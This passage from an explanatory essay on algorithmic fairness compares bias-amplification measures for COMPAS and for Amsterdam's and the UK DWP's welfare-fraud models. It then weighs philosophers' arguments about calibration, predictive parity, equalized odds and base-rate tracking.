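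Barenstein did not try to fix every other problem with the data. The records may miss arrests made elsewhere after people left Florida. Judges may also have acted on the scores, and a longer stay in jail can itself affect whether someone reoffends.

### A measure on which COMPAS barely amplifies bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found almost no "bias amplification" in COMPAS. They defined and scaled their measure differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict a doubling of the gap.

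For each group, the measure takes the share of people the model predicts to be positive and subtracts the share who actually are. The difference counts as amplification if it exaggerates the pattern in the records and as a reduction if it weakens that pattern. The measure then averages the differences over the groups. In ProPublica's table, the share of defendants rated as higher risk is 7.4 points above the recidivism rate for Black defendants and 4.6 points below it for white defendants. Both differences exaggerate the recorded pattern, and their average is 6 points, or 0.06.

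With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, this measure is half the amount by which the output disparity exceeds the base-rate gap, provided that the same group has the higher rate in both. A value as small as 0.06 can therefore mean that the model has doubled the gap, from 0.12 in the recorded outcomes to 0.24 in its outputs.

An older measure, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2017 for image recognition, compares a group's share of positive predictions with its share of actual positives. Among Black and white defendants only, Black defendants were 66% of the recidivists and 72% of those rated as higher risk, a difference of about 0.055 before rounding.

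Wang and Russakovsky criticize the older measure because it doesn't account for the size of the groups. In a large collection of photographs with about 2.5 times as many men as women, 56% of the people shown with an oven are men. The older measure therefore associates ovens with men, although a woman in the collection is more likely than a man to appear with one. If a model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure would record a reduction in bias.

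The older measure is also sensitive to thresholds. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the model's threshold so that it labelled the right proportion of people in the same photographs as men, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. COMPAS left almost no room for such an adjustment, because ProPublica's cutoff already rated 46% of defendants as higher risk, close to the 45% recidivism rate in its data. Even so, the gap between the groups in higher-risk ratings was twice the gap in recorded recidivism.

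Both measures compare predictions with the records, whereas Yeom and Tschantz compare predictions with the true characteristic. A model that predicted re-arrest perfectly would score zero on Wang and Russakovsky's measure even if every difference in arrests between groups came from biased policing. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge that their measure is therefore less suitable than others for judging how fairly a system allocates resources.

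### Amsterdam's Smart Check

COMPAS was already in use when outsiders first examined it, but the city of Amsterdam spent years checking a model for bias before trying it on real welfare applicants. The model, Smart Check, used 15 characteristics to predict which applications deserved an investigation. The characteristics included an applicant's assets and previous benefits but not gender, nationality or age. Investigators could demand bank statements and even visit applicants at home.

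The city gave journalists the code and ran calculations for them on data that it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains enough figures on the original model to reconstruct the whole table for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (application deserved investigation) | 60% | 47% | 13 points |
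| Selection rate | 53% | 35% | 18 points |
| PPV | 67% | 60% | 6 points |
| FOR | 52% | 40% | 12 points |
| TPR | 59% | 44% | 15 points |
| FPR | 44% | 26% | 18 points |

The pattern resembles that of COMPAS. The group with the higher base rate has higher values in every row, and the output disparity is about 1.5 times the recorded gap.

Smart Check was a weaker predictor than COMPAS. Its PPV exceeded its FOR by only about 0.18, averaged over the two groups. With the average PPV and FOR in both groups, the city would have flagged 78% of non-Dutch applicants and 6% of Dutch ones, a disparity of 72 percentage points. These figures are rough, because the cutoffs needed for such different rates would probably change the gap between PPV and FOR.

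The base rates in the table, 60% and 47%, almost certainly come from the past investigations that the city used to train and test the model, since caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Those applicants had already aroused suspicion, so the rates may not hold for all applicants. If caseworkers had needed stronger grounds to investigate one group than another, the gap among investigated applicants would differ from the gap among all applicants. The city also admitted that deciding which applications "deserved" investigation was partly subjective.

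Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, rather than adopt predictive parity or equalized odds. The share was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. City officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and they thought comparing the reliability of the flags focused too narrowly on efficiency.

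A classifier can amplify a disparity even if it wrongly flags the same share of each group. A group's selection rate is the share flagged wrongly plus the share flagged correctly, so if the wrongly flagged shares are equal, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in correctly flagged shares. Smart Check correctly flagged 35.4% of non-Dutch applicants and 20.9% of Dutch applicants. Equalizing only the wrongly flagged shares would have left a disparity of 14.5 points, still larger than the recorded gap of 12.7 points.

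To reduce the bias, the city reweighted its training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The false positive shares became almost equal, but the gap in PPV grew.

A more accurate model can reduce the gaps between groups in both error rates and reliability, although Smart Check did not become more accurate. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the case when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

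In 2023, Amsterdam tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. City officials had written in the public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. During the pilot, however, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city stopped the pilot that November.

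The error rates themselves must have changed in the pilot, because the lower base rate among ordinary applicants does not explain why the bias reversed. The false positive share is the FPR multiplied by the share of the group whose applications are in order. In the training data, fewer non-Dutch applicants had applications in order, as a share of their group, so equal false positive shares required a higher FPR for them. Among ordinary applicants, most of whom have done nothing wrong, that higher FPR should have produced more wrongful flags for non-Dutch applicants. The opposite happened in the pilot, although with so few applications, part of the change in error rates could be chance.

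Stopping the pilot did not remove the bias from the process, because applications went back to the city's caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city had tested those caseworkers and found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### A British model with half the figures missing

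Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to find potentially fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. Staff review every request the model refers, without knowing that a model chose it. In April, Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reported that the model was still in use and still controversial. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing AI to choose Universal Credit claims for review.

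DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the fairness of the model in the year to March 2025. It compares groups by the share of requests referred and by the share of referrals that staff confirmed as fraudulent, which is the PPV. But it publishes only ratios. Multiplying the two ratios gives the relative amount of fraud that the model found per request:

| Group, and comparison group | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of PPVs | Ratio of fraud found per request |
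|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Aged 55 to 65, aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Couples, single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness, did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The model passes the weaker version of predictive parity for nationality because the difference in PPV is not statistically significant. It still refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals.

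Under DWP's own standard, a result is good if both ratios are above one or both are below one. Couples pass, even though their referrals are only a quarter as likely to be correct as those of single claimants. Couples are referred almost as often as single claimants, but the model finds only a fifth as much fraud among their requests. DWP counts the result for nationality as an inconsistency, which it hopes to reduce by retraining the model, even though the PPVs are almost equal.

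DWP's figures are not enough to tell whether the model amplifies the disparity between UK and non-UK nationals. An auditor needs each group's selection rate, PPV and FOR, which together determine the base rate and both error rates. DWP gives no absolute rates, and nothing about the fraud that the model misses in each group. If missed fraud were much more common among non-UK nationals, their higher referral rate might match a real difference. If it were equally common in both groups, the model would pass predictive parity in full and amplify the gap in recorded fraud.

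DWP also found that a referred request was 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as one in a random sample, which allows a rough estimate of the magnification. If the model refers few requests, the fraud rate among the rest is close to the overall rate, so the FOR is about a third of the PPV, and PPV − FOR is at most about 0.66. If the FOR is also the same for both nationalities, the output disparity must be at least 1.5 times the gap in fraud rates, and larger if many referrals were mistaken.

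The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of European citizens, investigated the model and closed the case in August 2026. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that classified information from DWP satisfied the watchdog that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. A large disparity is still possible, since other inputs may be correlated with nationality.

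DWP may already have some of the missing data. Its staff review a random sample of requests that the model scores as low-risk, partly to find out how much fraud the model misses. With enough of these cases, DWP could estimate the false omission rate separately for UK and non-UK nationals.

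## The moral case for each test

The British benefits model was about as reliable for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, yet it referred non-UK nationals' requests more than twice as often. An audit can establish both facts but not which of them matters for fairness. Philosophers have argued about this since the dispute over COMPAS, and the proof by Yeom and Tschantz weakens some of their positions more than others.

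The moral case for a test depends largely on whether it is meant to be sufficient for fairness or only necessary. If predictive parity were sufficient, a classifier that passed it would be fair even if it selected 95% of one group and 5% of the other, which few people would accept. If predictive parity is only necessary, a classifier can pass it and still be unfair, so the proof is no objection to it.

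### A score should mean the same thing for everyone

The usual argument for calibration starts from the person who has to act on a score. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, considers a judge who decides whom to detain before trial:

1. The judge needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is the cost of a wrongful detention divided by the combined cost of a wrongful detention and a wrongful release. If a wrongful detention is four times as bad as a wrongful release, the judge should detain people whose probability of re-arrest is above 4/5, or 80%.
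2. If mistakes are equally bad for members of both groups, fairness requires the same threshold for both.
3. Suppose that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of re-arrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and that the judge, unaware of this, detains everyone with an 8. At that score, the chance that a detention is a mistake is 20% for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants.
4. The judge is in effect using a lower threshold for Black defendants, and so treats their wrongful detention as less serious.

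Long allows different thresholds when mistakes harm one group more, as they may if detention does more damage in Black communities. He also denies that calibration is sufficient for fairness, because a calibrated score can be needlessly inaccurate and a decision-maker can choose the wrong threshold. The amplification proof therefore doesn't refute his position. The classifier in the three-band example selected half of group 0's best students and all of group 1's. It is unfair by his standard too, because it applies different rules to students with the same prospects.

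His argument is much stronger for calibrated scores than for predictive parity in yes-or-no decisions. A single threshold on a calibrated score usually produces decisions that fail predictive parity. Achieving parity generally requires a different rule for each group, which conflicts with step 2 when mistakes are equally harmful.

### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for a predictor so plainly fair that any test it fails cannot be necessary for fairness. In his example, each person is randomly assigned a coin and a room, A or B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses this chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

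In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten people have 60% coins and ten have 40% coins. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |
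| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |

The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant evidence, and no other method could be expected to do as well. It still fails every test in the table, even though the base rates are equal. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration within groups. He concludes that none of the others is necessary for fairness, although failing one may still be some evidence of unfairness.

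Predictive parity is one of the tests the predictor fails, so the example does not defend it against Yeom and Tschantz. The example also raises a difficulty for them. The rooms contain equal numbers of people who get heads, but the predictor's selection rate is 10 percentage points higher in room A, and that whole gap is disparity amplification. If nothing in the story is unfair, amplification cannot be unfair in itself. Yeom and Tschantz can accept this, because they treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, and an investigation of the rooms would find nothing wrong.

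Hedden admits that rooms are unlike races or sexes, which have a history of oppression and influence both people's features and their behaviour. A reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the other criteria are not necessary for every system but argues that they might be for some widely used ones. Fleisher explains the reasoning in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*: a coin's label gives that coin's own chance, whereas most real systems infer one person's chance from other people's records. He answers with a modified example in which coins come from factory runs and each label is estimated from the past behaviour of coins in the same run. The predictions then depend on other coins but still seem fair.

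Hedden's brief argument for calibration resembles Long's. He argues that if the same score is different evidence for different groups, the predictor seems to treat people differently because of their group. He thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, so the amplification proof does not refute his view either.

Hedden acknowledges that calibration can conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10% coin and everyone in room B has a 30% coin. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for room A and 0.3 for room B. Hedden would rather base scores on the room people are in than give up calibration. A threshold of 0.2 would select everyone in room B and nobody in room A.

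Hedden argues that any unfairness in such an outcome lies in the decision or in society, and that the remedy usually belongs there too. He compares the situation to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers more, which a city could offset with a tax cut instead of exemptions. But he recognizes that an algorithm's designers often control only the algorithm, and may then have good reason to change a predictor that is itself fair.

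### Whether a higher false positive rate wrongs anyone

Long also argues directly against equal false positive rates. A teacher grades two sections of a course. In section 1, ten papers deserve a B and 20 deserve an A; in section 2, the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives ten Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2. In each section, 80% of the Bs are correct. Two of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 therefore get a B by mistake (10%), compared with four of the ten in section 2 (40%).

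Filbert, a student in section 2 whose A paper got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to be wronged as he would have been in section 1. Long answers in three steps:

1. The higher false positive rate gives Filbert no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper in the same way.
2. If an inequality gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain of unfairness on the basis of it.
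3. If nobody can complain, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

The first step holds only if the teacher ignores which section a student is in. The same figures could come from a teacher who reads section 2's papers carelessly, and Filbert would then have good reason to want to move. In the almost maximally disparate classifier with ε = 0.1, a future graduate has a 7.6% chance of selection in group 0 and a 96.8% chance in group 1, and so has good reason to prefer group 1. Long could reply that this student is wronged by the use of separate rules for the two groups, and that the unequal error rates are only a symptom. That seems right, but Long would then be conceding that error rates can reveal a wrong even when PPVs and FORs are equal.

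The grading example also lacks the amplification that Yeom and Tschantz object to, because the teacher gives Bs to exactly the share of each section that deserves them. The teacher's grades fail full predictive parity, since an A is mistaken 10% of the time in section 1 and 40% of the time in section 2.

Long's second argument starts from the fact that, with calibrated scores, equal false positive rates generally require a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate. Suppose a court uses COMPAS to give cash to defendants at high risk of re-arrest. To equalize false positive rates, the court would have to require a higher risk from Black defendants before giving them any money. Long thinks fairness gives the court no reason to do that, so he concludes that unequal false positive rates are not a form of unfairness.

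Someone who cares about error rates could answer that such a reason exists, but concern for a disadvantaged group outweighs it. That answer could work in the cash example but not for Filbert's course, where neither section is disadvantaged and raising section 2's grades still seems unjustified. Long accepts, though, that false positive rates can matter indirectly. For example, if a court wrongly detains a large share of a community's harmless members, each further detention may do more damage to that community.

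### Who acts on the score

Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, think the answer depends on how people use the prediction. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination against a socially important group, which normally requires leaving that group worse off.

In their first example, Ann and Bob use a film recommender that estimates the probability that they will enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth -1, and not watching is worth 0, so each should watch any film with a probability above 50%. If all probabilities are equally common, Ann, whose scores are calibrated, gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. Bob's scores, like those of other men, are wrong. If they lead him to watch every film with a true probability above 30%, he gains an average of only 0.21.

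Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Men and women might receive the same number of bad recommendations, but men might have a 10% chance of enjoying each of those films and women a 40% chance. The expected loss per film is 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. Loi and Heitz conclude that miscalibration discriminates against men here, because people rely on the score to make decisions for their own benefit.

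In Loi and Heitz's second example, a judge uses a high-risk or low-risk label to decide who gets parole. The only harm they count is detaining someone who would not have reoffended. If the false positive rates are equal, men and women who would not have reoffended face the same average risk of that harm. The label may be less reliable for one sex, but Loi and Heitz find no discrimination because this leaves neither sex worse off.

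This conclusion depends on averaging the harm over only the people who would not reoffend. Suppose the false positive rate is 20% for both sexes, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women would reoffend. The judge then wrongly detains 8% of all the men and 12% of all the women. Amsterdam chose to equalize false positives as a share of each whole group, and by that standard the judge's rule does leave women worse off.

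The amplification proof is compatible with Loi and Heitz's view. If men watch more films than women, the gap harms nobody, so its size hardly matters. A gap in detention does matter, but in that case Loi and Heitz are willing to give up predictive parity regardless of the proof.

### What unequal errors may signal

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman made an influential case for comparing error rates between groups in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). As Loi and Heitz report, she holds that equal predictive accuracy mainly concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness also concerns how to treat them. Every decision rule trades false positives against false negatives. If the balance differs between groups, the rule may give less weight to a wrongful detention in one of them.

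Her measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's data it is about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). COMPAS's errors therefore tended to be harsh for Black defendants and lenient for white ones.

The main objection is that the ratio of false positives to false negatives depends on how risk is distributed as well as on how anyone weighs the two mistakes, a problem called infra-marginality. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the predictor treats both rooms identically. But Hellman, as Hedden notes, regards unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness and does not claim that fairness requires equal ones. On that reading, the example does not refute her, because possible evidence of unfairness can be present where there is none.

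The amplification proof strengthens her case, because its classifier satisfies predictive parity but would fail a test of equal ratios. With ε = 0.1, the ratio is 0.035 in group 0 and 28.5 in group 1, about 800 times as high. But equal ratios would not limit the disparity. Suppose half of each group has the positive outcome, and the false positive and false negative rates are 1% and 0.1% in group 0 and 100% and 10% in group 1. The ratio is 10 in both groups, but the classifier selects 50% of group 0 and 95% of group 1.

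David Gray Grant goes further than Hellman, arguing in 2023 that procedural fairness requires a revised version of equalized odds, which is meant to escape the standard objections. This version keeps the limit on output disparity only if it still implies equal error rates. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, lists Grant among the philosophers who have tried to restore criteria that others had demoted.

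Long suggests that equal false positive rates are appealing because they resemble the result of a fair lottery. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are all known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 of them have to stay behind. A fair lottery gives each person the same 20% chance of exclusion, so on average equal shares of men and women miss out. But Long objects that a court does not know who is harmless. It has to judge each person by the evidence, and it can equalize the rates only by treating equally risky people differently.

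Defenders of equalized odds can reply, as Hardt and colleagues do, that the court, rather than harmless defendants, should bear the consequences of its uncertainty.

### An ordinary hiring committee

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, asks whether anyone applies the calibration standard outside the debate about algorithms. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified applicants correctly, whatever their sex:

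| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 180 (36%) | 20 (4%) |
| Judged qualified | 194 (38.8%) | 66 (13.2%) |
| Qualified, among those judged qualified | 83.5% | 27.3% |
| Wrongly judged qualified, among the unqualified | 10% | 10% |

Researchers often look for hiring bias with audit studies, in which they send employers identical applications under men's and women's names. Such a study would find no bias in this committee. Yet the committee's verdicts are far less reliable for women, so it fails predictive parity badly. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that three claims cannot all be true:

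- A lack of calibration is not unfair bias in hiring.
- Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
- A lack of calibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

He gives up the third claim. He argues that denying the first would have odd results. If the committee gave every man a few extra points for being male, women's verdicts might still be less reliable, and men could then complain of bias against them while enjoying an advantage. He keeps the second because he finds no relevant difference in the use of a computer, the involvement of the state, or the fact that punishment harms people while a job benefits them.

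Lippert-Rasmussen also turns Long's argument about Filbert against calibration. An unqualified man has a 10% chance of being wrongly judged qualified by the committee, and his chance would be the same if he were a woman. He therefore has no reason to wish he were a woman and, by Long's reasoning, no complaint. Lippert-Rasmussen limits his conclusion to miscalibration that comes from different base rates. If equal numbers of men and women were qualified, unequal reliability might well be a sign of prejudice.

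A defender of calibration can reply that the committee is overlooking evidence. The women lack qualifications because they lack work experience, which a CV normally shows. A committee that gave experience its proper weight might be calibrated while judging everyone by one standard, although its error rates would generally differ between groups. Hedden's predictor and Lippert-Rasmussen's committee fail opposite tests, but both ignore group membership, which may be why both seem fair.

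The amplification proof supports Lippert-Rasmussen. The committee's output disparity is 25.6 points, less than the 32-point gap in qualifications. Predictive parity would require a disparity of at least 32 points, so enforcing it would widen the gap between men's and women's chances.

### One person, many groups

Hu objects to the idea that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. She imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to people in eight equal-sized groups, defined by race, age and sex. Among people with this score, 80% of Black people and 80% of white people have the predicted outcome, as do 80% of 35-year-olds and 80% of 20-year-olds. But the figure is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women.

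Emily is white, 20 years old and female, and her score is 8. Her chance of the outcome depends on the group she is compared with:

| Group | Share with the outcome, among members with a score of 8 |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Calibration by race does not settle which of these figures applies to Emily, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Hu argues that the "same meaning" argument takes for granted that race is the right reference class for everyone. Calibrating for more groups makes predictions more accurate but does not remove the problem. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because any other predictor is miscalibrated for the group of people it gets wrong.

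Defenders of calibration might fall back on the claim that scores mean the same for each racial group on average. Hu thinks this is little consolation to Emily, who has to live with a decision about herself. Or they might agree with Hedden that calibration protects people from unfairness *because of* their group. Hu replies that if a judge looks only at the score, no statistic can show that the judge treated Emily as a white person rather than as a woman or a 20-year-old.

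A weaker version of the argument still holds. If a score is calibrated by race, someone who knows only a defendant's score and race learns nothing more about the defendant's risk from race, and so has no reason to use it. This is useful, but it falls well short of ensuring that every score of 8 means the same thing. Hu still leaves room for calibration as a diagnostic.

Her objection applies to any comparison of groups, including equalized odds and disparity amplification. Suppose that a university has equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and that half of each group will graduate. A classifier selects every future graduate among the white men and the Black women, and nobody else. The TPR is 50% and the FPR is zero for each race and each sex, so the classifier passes equalized odds for both. Yet it selects 50% of white men and no white women, so the limit on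 disparity holds only for the groups that an auditor has compared.

### Base-rate tracking

Benjamin Eva's *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022) rejects calibration as a necessary condition for fairness and proposes base-rate tracking in its place. This condition requires the difference between the groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The idea is that an algorithm may treat two groups differently only to the extent that the groups really differ.

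His example, which Hu reproduces, is a car insurer that scores drivers by their credit history alone. The four groups are equally large:

| Drivers | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

The scores are not calibrated by age. Among drivers with a score of 5%, the old are safer than the young, and among those with a score of 10%, the old are riskier. But both age groups have the same average risk (3.75%) and the same average score (7.5%), so the scores pass base-rate tracking. Eva considers them fair to both age groups because the two errors cancel out.

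Hu doubts that many people share this intuition. An old driver with good credit gains nothing from the leniency shown to an old driver with bad credit. The insurer also separates young drivers by a feature unrelated to their risk. She adds that base-rate tracking depends on the same questionable step from a group's average to an individual's treatment.

Base-rate tracking is closely related to disparity amplification. Scores calibrated within groups always satisfy base-rate tracking, because each group's average score equals its base rate. Decisions based on those scores may still violate it, as in the 0.50/0.51 example.

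When base-rate tracking is applied to yes-or-no decisions, coded as 1 and 0, a group's average score is its selection rate, so the output disparity must equal the base-rate gap. At the university, that gap is 20 points. Classifier A fails with a disparity of 33.3 points and classifier B fails with 12, while the mixture of the two passes with 20. Base-rate tracking is stricter than a ban on amplification, which would also accept classifier B. It also depends on the direction of the gap, so a classifier that selects each group at the other group's graduation rate fails, even though it doesn't amplify the disparity.

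The amplification proof therefore affects Eva's criterion differently depending on whether the criterion is applied to scores or to decisions. It has the same gap as calibration when applied to scores, though Eva does not claim that it is sufficient for fairness. Applying it to decisions closes that gap but, when the base rates differ, also rules out every imperfect classifier that passes predictive parity.

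Base-rate tracking also has counterexamples. Fleisher describes a city that gives every house the maximum score for lead paint, because removing lead is cheap and missing it could poison children. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes, but average scores are equal across groups, so the city fails both base-rate tracking and calibration, yet nobody has a reasonable complaint. Grant describes a lender that overestimates the risk of some Black applicants, all of whom are so far from the cutoff that they get their loans anyway.

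### Comparing people who are alike

Fabian Beigang's *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023) tries to keep both predictive parity and equalized odds. According to Fleisher, it makes the two tests more compatible by modifying them with a "matching" procedure. Matching generally means comparing people in one group with similar people in the other.

An auditor could remove the conflict this way at the university by comparing 300 students from the top band, 600 from the middle and 300 from the bottom in each group. Half of the students in each matched sample graduate, so the base rates are equal. Any rule that depends only on the band then gives both samples the same results. For instance, if the university selects only the top band, the PPV is 80%, the FOR 40%, the TPR 40% and the FPR 10% in both samples.

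Matching of this kind would detect a classifier built to separate the groups. The three-band classifier that passed predictive parity with a 67-point disparity selects 25% of the matched students in group 0 and 75% of those in group 1, and it fails both matched tests. But matching would not prevent ordinary amplification. The rule that selects only the top band passes both matched tests, although in the full population it turns a 20-point gap in graduation rates into a 33-point gap in selection rates.

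Someone who thinks fairness means treating similar people alike can accept that result, but they still have to decide which similarities count. Fleisher warns that matching relies on assumptions that real cases often do not meet. He also thinks Beigang's versions are open to counterexamples like those against the original tests.

Fleisher treats every statistical criterion as evidence whose weight depends on the case. The amplification proof helps determine that weight. If a developer had a motive to exclude a group, passing predictive parity is weak evidence of fairness, because the developer could have built a classifier that passes the test and still excludes the group.

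### Fairness as a property of institutions

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the whole debate is misplaced because fairness belongs to the institution that makes decisions, including its goals, staff and appeal procedures. An algorithm's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed yet, which some critics consider unjust whatever the error rates. He cites a survey in which researchers asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The researchers concluded that no existing tool could identify people dangerous enough to justify detention.

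How officials use a score can matter more than the score itself. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Research traced this difference to judges in mostly white rural counties, who relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did.

Bias audits can also distract from worse faults. Narayanan points to companies that advertise audits of their hiring software but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders check whether it predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when researchers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could pass a fairness test and still be insulting to everyone who has to use it.

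Defenders of statistical tests can answer that institutions are hard to change and that measurements sometimes force them to act. Narayanan partly agrees, and credits public scrutiny with some corrections, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener biased against women. He accepts unequal error rates as a useful diagnostic but opposes treating any metric as a constraint that a system must satisfy.

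The amplification proof illustrates Narayanan's complaint by showing that a classifier can pass a respected test while almost completely excluding a group. But he would not replace predictive parity with a cap on output disparity. When Amazon offered same-day delivery in the neighbourhoods where it was cheapest, the share of white residents who could get it was more than double the share of Black residents. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how large a gap a company may leave and how much responsibility it bears for past injustice. Yeom and Tschantz come close to agreeing, since they leave the choice of α, the fraction of a recorded gap that a classifier may reproduce, partly to public dialogue.
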